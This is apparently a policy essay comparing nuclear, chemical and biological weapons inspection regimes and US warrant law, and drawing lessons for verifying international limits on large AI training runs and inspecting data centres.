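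Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which Grossi has said could be enough for up to ten bombs. The agency should normally check such material every month, but it has not been able to since the strikes. It also does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the first war began.

At the agency's board meeting on 19 November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They pointed out that Grossi saw no technical reason for inspectors to stay away (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. Iran's envoy said blaming his country reversed cause and effect, according to PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued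 military threats* (2026).

Iran would have a reason to refuse inspection whether it was keeping the uranium for a weapon or protecting it from airstrikes. Inspectors have to establish where the uranium is, and an attacker would want the same information. Managed access is little help here, because it protects secrets that inspectors don't need to know, and they do need to know the location. The agency could withhold the location from its member governments, but Iran would have to trust that none of them had a source inside the agency.

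Coe and Vaynman had noticed a related problem in the 2015 nuclear deal. Inspectors watched Iran's reactors and enrichment plants closely but had no easy access to military bases, where visits could have helped American planners choose targets. The deal did not protect the plants, which the attackers bombed in 2025. There is no public evidence that the attackers relied on inspectors' data, and Western governments had known about the plants at Natanz and Fordow before inspectors first went there.

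### Whether better analysis makes the problem worse

Daley argues that AI will worsen this conflict, because better analysis lets a rival learn more from the same data. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a compute threshold. Chips would supply attestations, which are cryptographically signed statements about what they had run. A series of attestations might reveal how often a laboratory experiments, and records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine this data with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements. It could also store the data and analyse it again years later with better AI.

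Daley expects a government that fears such analysis to supply less data, which would leave its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement would then use that uncertainty to demand more access, which would increase the fear of spying.

The radio intercepts in Iraq show that the same data can reveal both hidden weapons and a ruler's movements. But better analysis does not necessarily leave less room for agreement. In the invented example, if AI doubles both the chance of detection from a given set of records and what an enemy learns from them, the inspected country can hand over half as many records, and both sides are where they started. If AI doubles detection but triples what the enemy learns, the agreement fails, because the highest chance of detection the country can safely allow drops from 75% to 50%.

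Stored data is a good reason to expect a rival's intelligence gains to grow faster than the benefits of verification. By 2032 it may hardly matter whether a training run in 2027 broke the rules, but a rival could still use the records to learn about a country's computing. But AI also helps governments learn more without inspections. Better satellites made agreements easier in the Cold War because each side needed less cooperation from the other. If a rival can already work out a laboratory's schedule from its electricity use, an attestation gives away little more.

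The risk of exposure also depends on how much a device is allowed to report. If it reports only yes or no once a week on whether a data centre has broken the limit, a year of reports contains at most 52 bits of information, fewer than the 56 a computer normally uses to store the word "missile". Because the device reports every week whether or not anything has happened, the timing reveals nothing. But declarations of permitted runs would still show how often a laboratory trains large models, and someone would have to check that no large group of chips lacked the device. Both governments would also have to trust the hardware, and China already suspects American chips of containing hidden tracking functions.

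Daley proposes what he calls filterability, meaning that the system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined government. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six narrow tasks, but not across a whole inspection system. His argument also assumes that both countries want early warning of each other's progress. A government that expected a lasting advantage from its lead would have little reason to join, however little the checks revealed.

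Before governments commit to treaty positions, Daley wants laboratories, chipmakers and independent scientists to test what possible verification systems would detect and what secrets they would leak. The scientists who developed the monitoring system for the nuclear test-ban treaty did something similar, but it took them two decades, and he doubts there is that much time for AI.

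## Whether unequal treatment does more damage than intrusion

Early in 1967, West German politicians complained that inspectors from communist countries would steal their nuclear industry's secrets. In *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Hughes (1967), the US State Department's head of intelligence, told the secretary of state that West Germans were angrier about the prospect of ranking below Britain and France forever than about the possible theft of secrets.

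The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in March 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. They promise to pursue disarmament but can keep their weapons in the meantime, and they do not have to admit inspectors. All other members give up nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, which are the IAEA's checks on nuclear material, throughout their civilian nuclear industries.

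Wilhelm Grewe, West Germany's ambassador to NATO, said the treaty would "institutionalize inequality" among the main European countries. Western officials could answer the fear of spying by pointing out that a government had the right to reject any individual inspector, but they had no similar answer to Grewe's objection. However, complaints about fairness, like complaints about espionage, can hide other motives. Hughes reports that the American embassy in Bonn suspected some critics wanted West Germany to be free to build a bomb one day.

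Governments disliked IAEA inspection even before the NPT. David Fischer, a former IAEA official who wrote a history of the agency, recalls that in 1961 the idea of foreigners inspecting their most advanced plants shocked many of them, and that they worried more because the leading nuclear powers were exempt. A few years later, the United States told the countries that bought its reactors and fuel to accept IAEA inspectors in place of American ones. All except Japan objected strenuously at first. They were already used to inspection, but they were on friendly terms with the American inspectors, and the IAEA's might come from a hostile country. They gave in because they needed American fuel.

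### What the inspected countries won

In 1970 the IAEA set up a committee to write a model safeguards agreement for countries without nuclear weapons. Delegates from 48 countries took part, and the agency's board approved the text in April 1971. (The agency issued the corrected version in June 1972.) West Germany's representative in Vienna, Ungerer (1971), in *safeguards*, wrote that industrial countries had feared discrimination against their civilian nuclear companies. The committee responded mainly by limiting what inspectors could do. The IAEA's model agreement contains these rules:

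- On routine visits, inspectors can go only to "strategic points", which are agreed places where they can best measure or watch nuclear material.
- The agency can ask for only the minimum information it needs, and it must protect commercial secrets. If a design is especially sensitive, inspectors study it in the country and leave it there.
- A government can reject an inspector, although the agency's board can step in if repeated refusals impede inspections.
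- Inspections must avoid hampering a country's economic and technological development.
- The agency can spend only a limited number of days a year on routine inspections.

The limit on days depends on the type of plant.

| Type of plant | Most routine inspection in a year |
|---|---|
| Any plant with very little nuclear material (E up to 5) | One visit |
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 inspector-days |
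| Plant handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E inspector-days, or 450 if that is more |
| Any other plant | 100 + 0.4 × E inspector-days |

E is the amount of nuclear material the plant holds or handles in a year, whichever is greater, measured in units equivalent to one kilogram of plutonium. A plant with 900 kilograms of plutonium could face up to 900 inspector-days a year, which is 30 times the square root of 900. A plant with 3,600 kilograms could face up to 1,800, twice as many for four times the plutonium. This slower growth in inspections helped countries that planned very large plants.

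The inspected countries also compared themselves with each other. West Germany belonged to Euratom, the European Community's nuclear organisation, which had its own inspectors. West Germany signed the NPT in November 1969 but would not ratify it until Euratom and the IAEA had agreed on safeguards, according to US Embassy Bonn's *NPT* (1969). Euratom's members wanted the IAEA only to spot-check Euratom's work. The IAEA refused, but in 1973 it agreed to a joint system in which Euratom would spend more inspector-days at each plant than the IAEA.

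Japan insisted on the same terms. Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, writing in the same collection as Ungerer, had called for "complete equality of treatment". Japan got nearly what it wanted, on condition that it build a national inspection system as capable and independent as Euratom's. The IAEA's negotiators said the reasons for these special arrangements were purely technical. Fischer calls this "a convenient fiction", because the negotiators needed the arrangements to get West Germany and Japan to ratify the treaty. West Germany ratified it in 1975 and Japan in 1976.

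### The nuclear powers' voluntary offers

President Lyndon Johnson tried to address the larger inequality in December 1967. Hibbs (2013), in *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy*, quotes his promise that the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". The IAEA could inspect all American nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance. President Jimmy Carter later explained that Johnson wanted to show that safeguards would not put any country at a commercial disadvantage. West Germany said in its talking points for a 1969 meeting in Washington, which appear in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 14146 From the Embassy in Germany to the Department of State*, that it was vitally important for the Americans to keep the promise.

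All five nuclear powers eventually made such offers. The Soviet Union had usually rejected foreign inspectors as spies, but in 1982 it offered to let the IAEA into some of its civilian plants, and China's agreement followed in 1988. The American and British offers covered most civilian activities, while the other three covered less.

In practice, the IAEA has inspected very little in these countries. Inspections cost money, and the agency learns almost nothing by checking that a country with thousands of warheads has not diverted a little more uranium. Hibbs cites a 1996 estimate that covering about 875 sites in the five nuclear powers, India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 inspector-days a year, when the agency was using 8,200 for all its work. For years its policy was to add inspections in the nuclear powers only if they had a specific benefit or another government paid.

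West Germany therefore ratified without equality with the nuclear powers. It got narrower inspections, the same treatment as its main civilian competitors in Europe and Japan, and an American promise that changed little in practice. This makes Hughes's account look incomplete. Status may have caused most of the anger, but negotiators won ratification with limits on inspectors and equal terms among industrial rivals. West Germany also had little room to refuse, and Hughes had predicted that it would eventually sign for the sake of its moral image.

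Some governments still object to the unequal treatment. At a board meeting in June 2013, one governor urged the nuclear powers to open more of their enrichment and reprocessing plants to inspectors. But Hibbs judges that most countries without nuclear weapons care far more about the nuclear powers' failure to disarm than about who has to admit inspectors. If so, sending more inspectors to American reactors would do little to address their main complaint.

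India calls the NPT discriminatory and has never joined. It exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998, yet in 2008 the main nuclear suppliers exempted it from their ban on trade with countries that refuse full inspection. A government that dislikes an unequal treaty could conclude from this that it would do better to stay out. But India's neighbour China had tested its first bomb in 1964, so India might have wanted its own even under a fairer treaty.

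### The Additional Protocol

The limits that industrial countries won in 1971 made it harder to find secret programmes. At Tuwaitha, a very large nuclear research centre near Baghdad, IAEA inspectors visited the declared reactors at one end of the site. Iraq carried out important parts of its weapons programme elsewhere on the site, behind a high earth bank. Fischer doubts that even far more curious inspectors would have learned much.

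After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's programme, the IAEA looked for ways to detect nuclear activities that a country had not declared. In May 1997 its board approved a model Additional Protocol, which a country can add to its safeguards agreement. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021), the aim is assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities. The protocol adds several powers to the older system:

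- The country must also declare its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research, the factories that make equipment such as centrifuge parts, and what it does in each building at a nuclear site.
- Inspectors can visit places beyond the strategic points, usually with 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a nuclear site, they can ask to see another building there in as little as two hours.
- Inspectors can swab surfaces for dust, which may contain traces of undeclared enrichment.

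Hosts can use managed access during these visits.

The protocol is voluntary. The IAEA (2025) reports that 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force by 30 June 2025. Of those 144, 138 had safeguards on all their nuclear material. For 31 states with such safeguards but no protocol, the IAEA could conclude for 2024 only that their declared material was still in peaceful use. It could not say whether they had undeclared material.

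Brazil is the best-known country to refuse the Additional Protocol. Its 2008 defence strategy ruled out new obligations under the NPT until the nuclear powers made progress on disarming. It also opposes making the protocol a standard part of safeguards, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a website of Hiroshima's prefectural government. South Africa agrees that the protocol is voluntary but wants every country to adopt it. It built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them around 1990, and concluded its own protocol in 2002.

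Brazil's objection to unequal treatment is real, and its governments have repeated it for decades. But Brazil also has secrets to protect. It builds its own centrifuges and wants a nuclear-powered submarine, and the Additional Protocol would let inspectors ask more about both. We can't tell from Brazil's refusal to accept the protocol how much each reason matters. South Africa shows that a country can resent the NPT's two classes of states and still accept stricter inspection.

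Unequal treatment has not stopped the system from growing among the protocol's supporters. In 2025 the agency made nearly 3,000 field checks and kept nearly 1,400 cameras running, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). But the inequality has made it harder to strengthen the rules for everybody, because each new duty falls mostly on countries that already carry the burden.

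### Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

Brazil has accepted a good deal of inspection under a reciprocal arrangement with Argentina. In the 1970s and 1980s the two countries were regional rivals under military rule, and both secretly worked on enriching uranium. As they returned to civilian government, their presidents began to visit each other's nuclear plants. In 1991 the two countries set up a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants. A second agreement that year brought in the IAEA, which inspects alongside ABACC.

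Argentina did not join the NPT until 1995, and Brazil did not join until 1998. Both had therefore accepted inspectors throughout their nuclear industries as equals, years before they accepted a treaty that put them in the lower class. This is the strongest evidence here that governments mind inspection less when it is mutual. However, conditions for mutual inspection were unusually good, because the rivalry had already faded and both new civilian governments wanted to bring their armed forces' nuclear work under control.

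ABACC does not have the protocol's broad rights to look for undeclared activities. In 2011 the main nuclear suppliers nevertheless agreed to temporarily accept a regional system of this kind in place of the protocol when considering sales of enrichment technology. Brazil and Argentina avoided a penalty for refusing the protocol, but the IAEA still lacks the access it would have gained.

Brazil also became involved in a dispute about secrecy, despite mutual inspection. In 2004 IAEA inspectors visited a new enrichment plant at Resende and found panels hiding the centrifuges. Brazil said it was protecting a valuable design developed by its navy. Some foreign experts suspected it wanted to hide where the technology came from.

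Inspectors can check an enrichment plant without studying the machines, because the uranium that goes in has to come out. Natural uranium is 0.711% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium and produces fuel enriched to 4% and waste at 0.3%.

1. Call the weight of the fuel P. The waste then weighs 1,000 − P.
2. The useful uranium going in must equal the useful uranium coming out, so 0.711 × 1,000 = 4P + 0.3 × (1,000 − P).
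3. P is therefore 411 ÷ 3.7, or about 111 kilograms, and the waste weighs about 889 kilograms.

If the inspectors weigh and test the material and get these figures, nobody has removed any declared uranium. But they would get the same figures if the operators fed in extra uranium through one hidden pipe and took the product out through another. Inspectors need to see the pipes to rule this out, but not how the centrifuges work.

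In the autumn of 2004, Brazil and the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed, roughly, that inspectors could see more of the pipes and valves around the centrifuges while Brazil kept the machines themselves covered. Diplomats had worried that Iran would demand the same screens if Brazil got them. When one country wins less intrusive inspection, others can demand the same concession as a matter of equal treatment.

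### Equal duties under New START

New START gave the United States and Russia the same limits and the same rights. Each could deploy up to 1,550 strategic nuclear warheads, as the treaty counted them, and conduct up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts told inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose a missile, and the hosts opened its front end but kept the warheads covered, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

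The two countries carried out 328 inspections between 2011 and March 2020, practically all they were allowed. Nine full years at the maximum rate would have come to 324. They also sent each other thousands of notifications about the movement and condition of their missiles and bombers. They agreed to stop inspections when the pandemic began.

In August 2022, six months after it invaded Ukraine, Russia refused to let inspections resume. It argued that the two sides no longer had equal access. Western countries had closed their airspace to Russian aircraft, and Russia said that visa restrictions also kept its inspectors from reaching American bases, while American inspectors could still get to Russia. The United States replied that nothing prevented Russian inspectors from travelling. Because the inspections were supposed to be reciprocal, Russia had a respectable reason to refuse them, whether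 or not its complaint was true.

President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023. He said the United States wanted to defeat Russia strategically and had no business inspecting its bases, and he accused the West of helping Ukraine attack a Russian bomber base. Russia promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data, stopping most notifications and revoking Russian inspectors' visas. American officials said they would reverse these steps if Russia returned to compliance, but it did not. The principle that had kept the two countries' duties equal now led each to match the other's withdrawal of cooperation.

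In September 2025, Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same, but his offer did not include inspections. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and President Trump called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension. A few days later, Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

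Equal burdens did not protect the treaty from the effects of an unrelated war. The unequal NPT has lasted more than half a century, while the equal treaty stopped working after nine years, which is hard to reconcile with the view that fairness is the key to durability. But the two treaties had different purposes. Under the NPT, the great powers mostly agree that other countries should not have the bomb, and they can withhold nuclear fuel and technology from countries that refuse inspection. Neither the United States nor Russia could put that kind of pressure on the other. They probably would have accepted inspection only on equal terms, even though those terms could not keep inspection going once relations collapsed.

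### Countries with and without advanced AI

For the same reason, the United States and China would probably insist on equal duties in an AI agreement. New START suggests that equal duties might get them to sign but would not protect inspections in a crisis, such as one over Taiwan.

Under an AI agreement, countries without the most advanced AI would be in a different position from countries without nuclear weapons under the NPT. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) identifies the targets of regulation as the five to ten companies that can afford the largest training runs. Nearly all of them are American or Chinese, so inspectors would spend most of their time in countries that already have the technology. Most other countries would have little for them to inspect, so their governments would be more likely to object to the limits than to inspections.

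An agreement that stopped all larger training runs tomorrow would let the leading companies keep the models they had already built, just as the NPT's cut-off date let five countries keep their bombs. Everyone else would have to depend on those companies. Critics call this "AI protectionism", meaning safety rules that mainly protect the countries and companies already ahead. In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, similarly warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

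The charge of unequal treatment fits some rules better than others. A limit on the largest training runs would hold back the leaders first and give others time to catch up, at least to the limit, while a ban on selling chips to some countries holds back only those countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration published an export rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced AI chips fairly freely, and the United States would refuse nearly all sales to China, Russia and some others. All other countries, including Poland, Switzerland and India, faced limits, although data-centre operators could qualify for more chips by meeting security and reporting conditions.

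The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department said it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Hughes had reported nearly the same thing from West Germany in 1967. The department also complained about the burden on American companies, so resentment abroad was not the only reason the rule failed.

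One common answer is to offer the inspected countries something in return. Belfield proposes an international AI agency that would monitor compliance and also share access to AI and its benefits. A separate agreement would let countries import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation of AI. Under the NPT, countries that give up nuclear weapons are similarly supposed to get help with civilian nuclear energy.

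Chips could be a powerful reward because so few companies can make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers, compared with six to 59 for each of the nuclear-related goods that suppliers control. In the 1960s, the United States used its hold over nuclear fuel in much the same way to get reluctant customers to accept IAEA inspectors.

A country that accepts inspection to get chips may stop accepting it when it can buy them elsewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) warns that a few companies will not control chipmaking for much longer. It also cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely. By then, access to chips might be a much weaker reward for accepting inspection. The paper lists concerns about national sovereignty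 among the main threats to controlling AI through chips, and making inspection a condition of importing them is likely to aggravate those concerns.

Sharing the technology can also spread the danger. In the 1970s West Germany agreed to sell Brazil reactors and enrichment technology under IAEA safeguards. The enrichment process proved uneconomic, but Fischer cites reports that engineers trained on it applied their knowledge of handling uranium gas to Brazil's secret centrifuge programme. A country that received thousands of AI chips for medical research could likewise move some to a secret project, or learn how to run a large cluster.

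Governments could reduce that risk by sharing access to finished models instead of chips. A hospital in Kenya could use an American model over the internet while the company running it watched for misuse. This would spread many of the benefits without giving anyone the means to train a rival model. But the company or its government could cut the hospital off at any time, so a country that objected to second-class status would have good reason to object to this arrangement too.

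## Why companies and courts accept some inspections and resist others

Governments sign inspection treaties, but companies own most of the chemical plants, drug factories and AI data centres that inspectors would want to see. American chemical manufacturers helped design the Chemical Weapons Convention and backed it in the Senate, even though it let foreign inspectors into their plants. American drug and biotechnology firms opposed a similar system for biological weapons, and the United States rejected that system in July 2001. Both industries had equipment that could make weapons, and both worried about trade secrets.

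### Chemical makers and drug makers

In 1978 the American delegation to the chemical weapons talks invited the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, to advise it. Tucker (1998) writes in *Strengthening the BWC* that the arrangement lasted several years and built trust on both sides. The association helped shape the rules on managed access and confidentiality, and trade bodies in Australia, Western Europe and Japan advised their own governments.

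Governments also tried out inspections at working plants. The United States ran one at a chemical plant in West Virginia in 1989, and Australia submitted a paper on another to the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, in February 1992. According to IDSA (2012), an Indian defence think tank, the world's chemical industry fully supported a global ban at a meeting with governments in Canberra in 1989. The American industry association later promised the treaty its "unqualified support", which Tucker considers crucial to the Senate's approval in 1997.

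The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but provides no inspectors. In 1995 its members began to negotiate a protocol that would add them. American agencies disagreed, so for three years the United States had no detailed position. The White House settled on one in January 1998 without consulting the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the drug companies' trade association.

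An early visit by foreign inspectors had already made the drug industry wary. In February 1994 Russian officials visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana, under an agreement that let the United States, Britain and Russia check one another for germ weapons work. The State Department organised the visit badly.

Drug companies also had more to lose from a single leak. Tucker cites a valuation of more than $1 billion for the DNA sequences in the microbe that produces human insulin. A false accusation could also hurt sales, since few patients would want medicine from a factory suspected of making germ weapons. *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests*, which sets out PhRMA's position, insists on "due process and the presumption of innocence". PhRMA would accept inspections only after a specific accusation, and only if three-quarters of the treaty's governing council voted for them. Under the chemical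 treaty, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it.

The drug companies objected mainly to routine visits, though there would have been few of them. In January 1998 Sweden proposed 50 random visits a year worldwide, ten for each of five regional groups, so all the Western countries together would have received ten. At that rate most companies would never have met an inspector, so they were probably more afraid of the harm one visit could do than of the everyday burden.

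In August 2000, scientists and drug industry representatives published *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues), a joint paper on how American law could protect companies under the protocol. It proposed that a plant's managers, not government officials, should decide what inspectors could see. Companies would help write the declarations about their plants and could comment on each proposed inspector. The two groups agreed on annual declarations, investigations of suspected violations and managed access, but disagreed about routine visits, which the scientists considered essential.

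### Why the United States rejected the protocol

Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, announced in Geneva on 25 July 2001 that the United States rejected the biological weapons protocol. In his speech, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he argued that the protocol would put secrets at risk and catch nobody. American officials had concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful or complete information.

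Mahley's reasoning began with the number of places to inspect. The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants, which need recognisable equipment because the chemicals are toxic and corrosive. If inspectors find an undeclared plant of this kind, that alone is suspicious. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work. Mahley put the number of relevant sites in the United States in the thousands, if not tens of thousands, and said that the list kept changing. Inspectors would see a nearly random sample of such sites, mostly in countries unlikely to be making weapons.

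Mahley also doubted that managed access could protect drug companies. A factory's total capacity can reveal the size of its market, and the layout of ordinary equipment can show why the factory is efficient. A company might have to hide so much that it looked guilty, and could then clear its name only by giving up its secrets. He also worried about American research on defences against germ weapons, and about countries that wanted existing export controls abolished in return for accepting inspections.

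Supporters of the proposed biological weapons protocol thought its American critics were asking too much of it. They wanted inspections to make a government less confident that it could hide a weapons programme, which inspectors could do without finding a bomb. Inspectors in Iraq had learned a good deal from records, including that Iraq had imported 17 tons of food for growing bacteria and could not account for it. However, those inspectors had far wider powers than the protocol would have granted. An evaluation paper to which Sims, of the London School of Economics, contributed called the American arguments illogical and said that several were about things not in the draft.

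At a press conference the same day (*Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001), Mahley denied that drug companies' lobbying had decided the matter. He was less critical of investigations at suspicious sites, which he thought might have some value outside this protocol. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that the talks would have reached an impasse even without him, because some governments had wanted to weaken the convention all along.

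The two industries faced different conditions in several respects, which makes it hard to say which one mattered most.

| | Chemical treaty | Biological protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation with American industry | From 1978, 15 years before the treaty was ready to sign | Little before 1998, three years into the talks |
| Cost to companies if the United States stayed out | Lost trade in listed chemicals with member countries | Nothing comparable |
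| Production needed for a useful weapon | Many tons, from a large plant | A few kilograms, from a 50-litre tank in a matter of weeks |
| The government's own secrets | Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the chemical arsenal in 1985 | The largest biodefence programme that any country in the talks had described |

The trade rules gave chemical companies a good reason to want the Senate to approve the treaty. Their association warned that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. But the industry had changed its mind about the treaty before that. *Opting Out of the Iron Triangle* (Winzoski, 2011) attributes the change largely to a wish to repair the industry's reputation after scandals such as Agent Orange, the toxic defoliant American forces sprayed in Vietnam. In 1990 the chemical company Occidental refused to sell the US Army an ingredient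 for nerve gas. Drug companies had no similar link with germ weapons, so they had no such damage to their reputation to repair.

Tucker blamed much of the drug industry's hostility on the lack of early consultation. The joint paper of 2000 suggests that consultation could have narrowed the dispute but perhaps not ended it. Drug companies already accepted intrusive inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration, whose inspectors visited their factories without a warrant and studied how they made their products. But a company needs the agency's approval to sell a drug, and an official who reveals its trade secrets commits a crime. International inspections would have given companies less protection and no approval to sell a drug in return.

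The companies' demands for managed access also helped the government's case, because they weakened the proposed inspections, which American officials then rejected as too weak. Some of those officials had their own reasons to avoid inspectors. Six weeks after Mahley's speech, *The New York Times* reported that the United States had secretly built a small germ factory in Nevada, to see how easily terrorists could build one, and had tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. The government considered this work defensive and legal, but inspectors might have asked awkward questions about it.

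The largest AI training runs, like chemical production, need big, recognisable sites. AI companies' secrets are more like a drug company's, since a finished model or the description of a new training method fits on a small drive. If training a dangerous model ever needs only a few chips, AI will resemble biology in its sites as well as its secrets, and Mahley's argument about the number of sites will apply to it too.

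### The American law on chemical inspections

In October 1998, Congress passed the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. Title 22 of the U.S. Code sets out how international inspectors gain access to private plants.

1. The government asks the owner or manager for consent, which they can refuse "for any reason or no reason".
2. If they refuse a routine inspection, officials ask a judge for an administrative warrant. They do not need evidence that the company has done anything wrong. They must show that the treaty covers the plant, that the inspectors chose it by the agreed procedure and that the visit stays within the yearly limits.
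3. If the application meets these conditions, the judge must issue the warrant promptly. The company normally has no part in the hearing. Anyone who then wilfully obstructs the inspection breaks the law.
4. For a challenge inspection without consent, officials need a criminal search warrant. A judge can grant one only if there is probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that a violation has occurred or is occurring.

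The agreed procedure selects plants that handle the less dangerous chemicals for inspection by weighted random draw, and the United States allows at most 20 such inspections a year. Inspectors cannot see prices, research, patent data or personnel files unless the treaty requires it. The plant's managers decide who takes a chemical sample, and no sample can leave the country for analysis. US law also lets companies sue the federal government over some losses that inspectors cause.

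The treaty requires so little evidence for a challenge inspection that an American judge might not find enough for a warrant. The treaty allows for this by letting a host country take account of its constitutional limits on searches. The American law also lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, which the treaty does not provide for.

In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, Tucker (2001) criticised three American exemptions: the president's power to refuse inspections on grounds of national security, the ban on sending samples abroad, and a rule that sharply limited how many plants had to be declared. He warned that other countries would copy them, and reported that India and Russia had already taken steps to do so. If Iran refused inspectors on grounds of national security, the United States could hardly complain. No president is publicly known to have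 used the power, but nobody has requested a challenge inspection that a president might want to refuse.

The United States was also three years late in declaring its chemical plants. Meanwhile, European companies received most of the inspections, until their governments refused to accept any more in 1999. When inspectors reached American plants, Tucker found, the companies were generally willing to compromise over access, but federal officials were not. The inspectorate responded by visiting the same companies repeatedly.

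Routine inspections have continued all the same. The inspectorate completed its 3,000th visit to industry in August 2015, according to the OPCW (2015). By September 2019 it had made 4,007 visits in more than 80 countries and was making 241 a year, according to a United Nations document. The rate later fell, and in its *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties* the UK government welcomed a budget that restores it in 2027. If the rate had never fallen, the total would reach about 5,750 at the end of 2026, so the true figure is lower.

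### When American inspectors need a warrant

The two kinds of warrant in the chemical law come from US Supreme Court decisions. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the court applies it to businesses as well as homes.

In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a San Francisco man had refused to let housing inspectors into his home without a warrant. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the city could not prosecute him for refusing, but it also made inspection warrants much easier to get than criminal search warrants. The city needed reasonable standards for choosing which buildings to inspect, such as their age or the time since the last inspection, and did not need evidence about his home in particular. In a companion case, the court applied the same rule to a locked warehouse.

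In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that a federal safety inspector needed a warrant to inspect a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho without the owner's consent. Bill Barlow, who ran the business, had asked the inspector whether anyone had complained. Nobody had, and Barlow sent him away. Under the ruling, the inspector could get a warrant without a complaint by showing that the business had been selected under a neutral plan. The government objected that employers would use the delay to hide hazards, but the court answered that inspectors could get a warrant in advance without telling the employer.

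The main exception is for a closely regulated industry, meaning one with such a history of government supervision that its owners cannot reasonably expect to keep inspectors out. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police had searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The court allowed the search and set three conditions for others like it:

- The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
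- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to make the regulation work.
- The law must tell owners that inspections will happen, and must limit when, where and what officials can search.

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) narrowed the exception. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and a hotel owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Supreme Court struck down the rule by five votes to four because owners had no chance to ask a neutral official to review a demand before they complied. Otherwise, an officer could harass an owner by demanding the register every day, and the owner could object only by risking arrest. The police could still issue a written order for the register and guard it until a judge ruled on the order.

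The majority in *Patel* also refused to treat hotels as closely regulated. It noted that the Supreme Court had recognised only four such industries: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. Lower courts have added others, such as trucking.

### An unannounced visit to a data centre

Suppose Congress limited the size of training runs, and federal inspectors arrived at a data centre unannounced. Belfield suggests that regulators might one day check whether anyone had tampered with the chips, and whether their findings matched the operator's reports of how it used the chips.

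The manager of a data centre could agree to let inspectors in. But many AI developers rent their computing from another company, and American courts have held that a landlord generally cannot consent to a search of a tenant's home, nor a hotel clerk to a search of a guest's room. The Supreme Court has not settled whether the owner of a data centre can consent to a search of machines that a customer is using. The answer may depend on the owner's contract with the customer.

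If the manager refused, the inspectors would need a warrant. Under *Barlow's* they could probably get one by showing that they had picked the site at random from all data centres above a certain size. They could get it the day before and keep the visit secret. American law would therefore probably allow surprise inspections, as long as Congress authorised them and a judge approved each one.

To inspect without a judge's approval, inspectors would have to persuade the courts that AI development is closely regulated. That would be difficult today, because the United States has no long-standing licensing system for it, and the data centres it uses also serve banks and hospitals. But in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about a quarry, the Supreme Court said that a new industry such as nuclear power should not escape these inspections just because its regulation is recent. The *Patel* majority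 added that the four recognised industries posed a clear and significant risk to public welfare, while hotels did not. Congress could license large AI developers and write detailed limits on inspections into the law, but judges would still have to decide how dangerous AI is, and experts disagree about that.

Under *Patel*, a developer would probably have to get a chance to object before handing over its training logs. Officers can guard a hotel register while a judge decides, but someone could alter a computer log in seconds, so inspectors would want the power to copy and seal the records before the judge rules.

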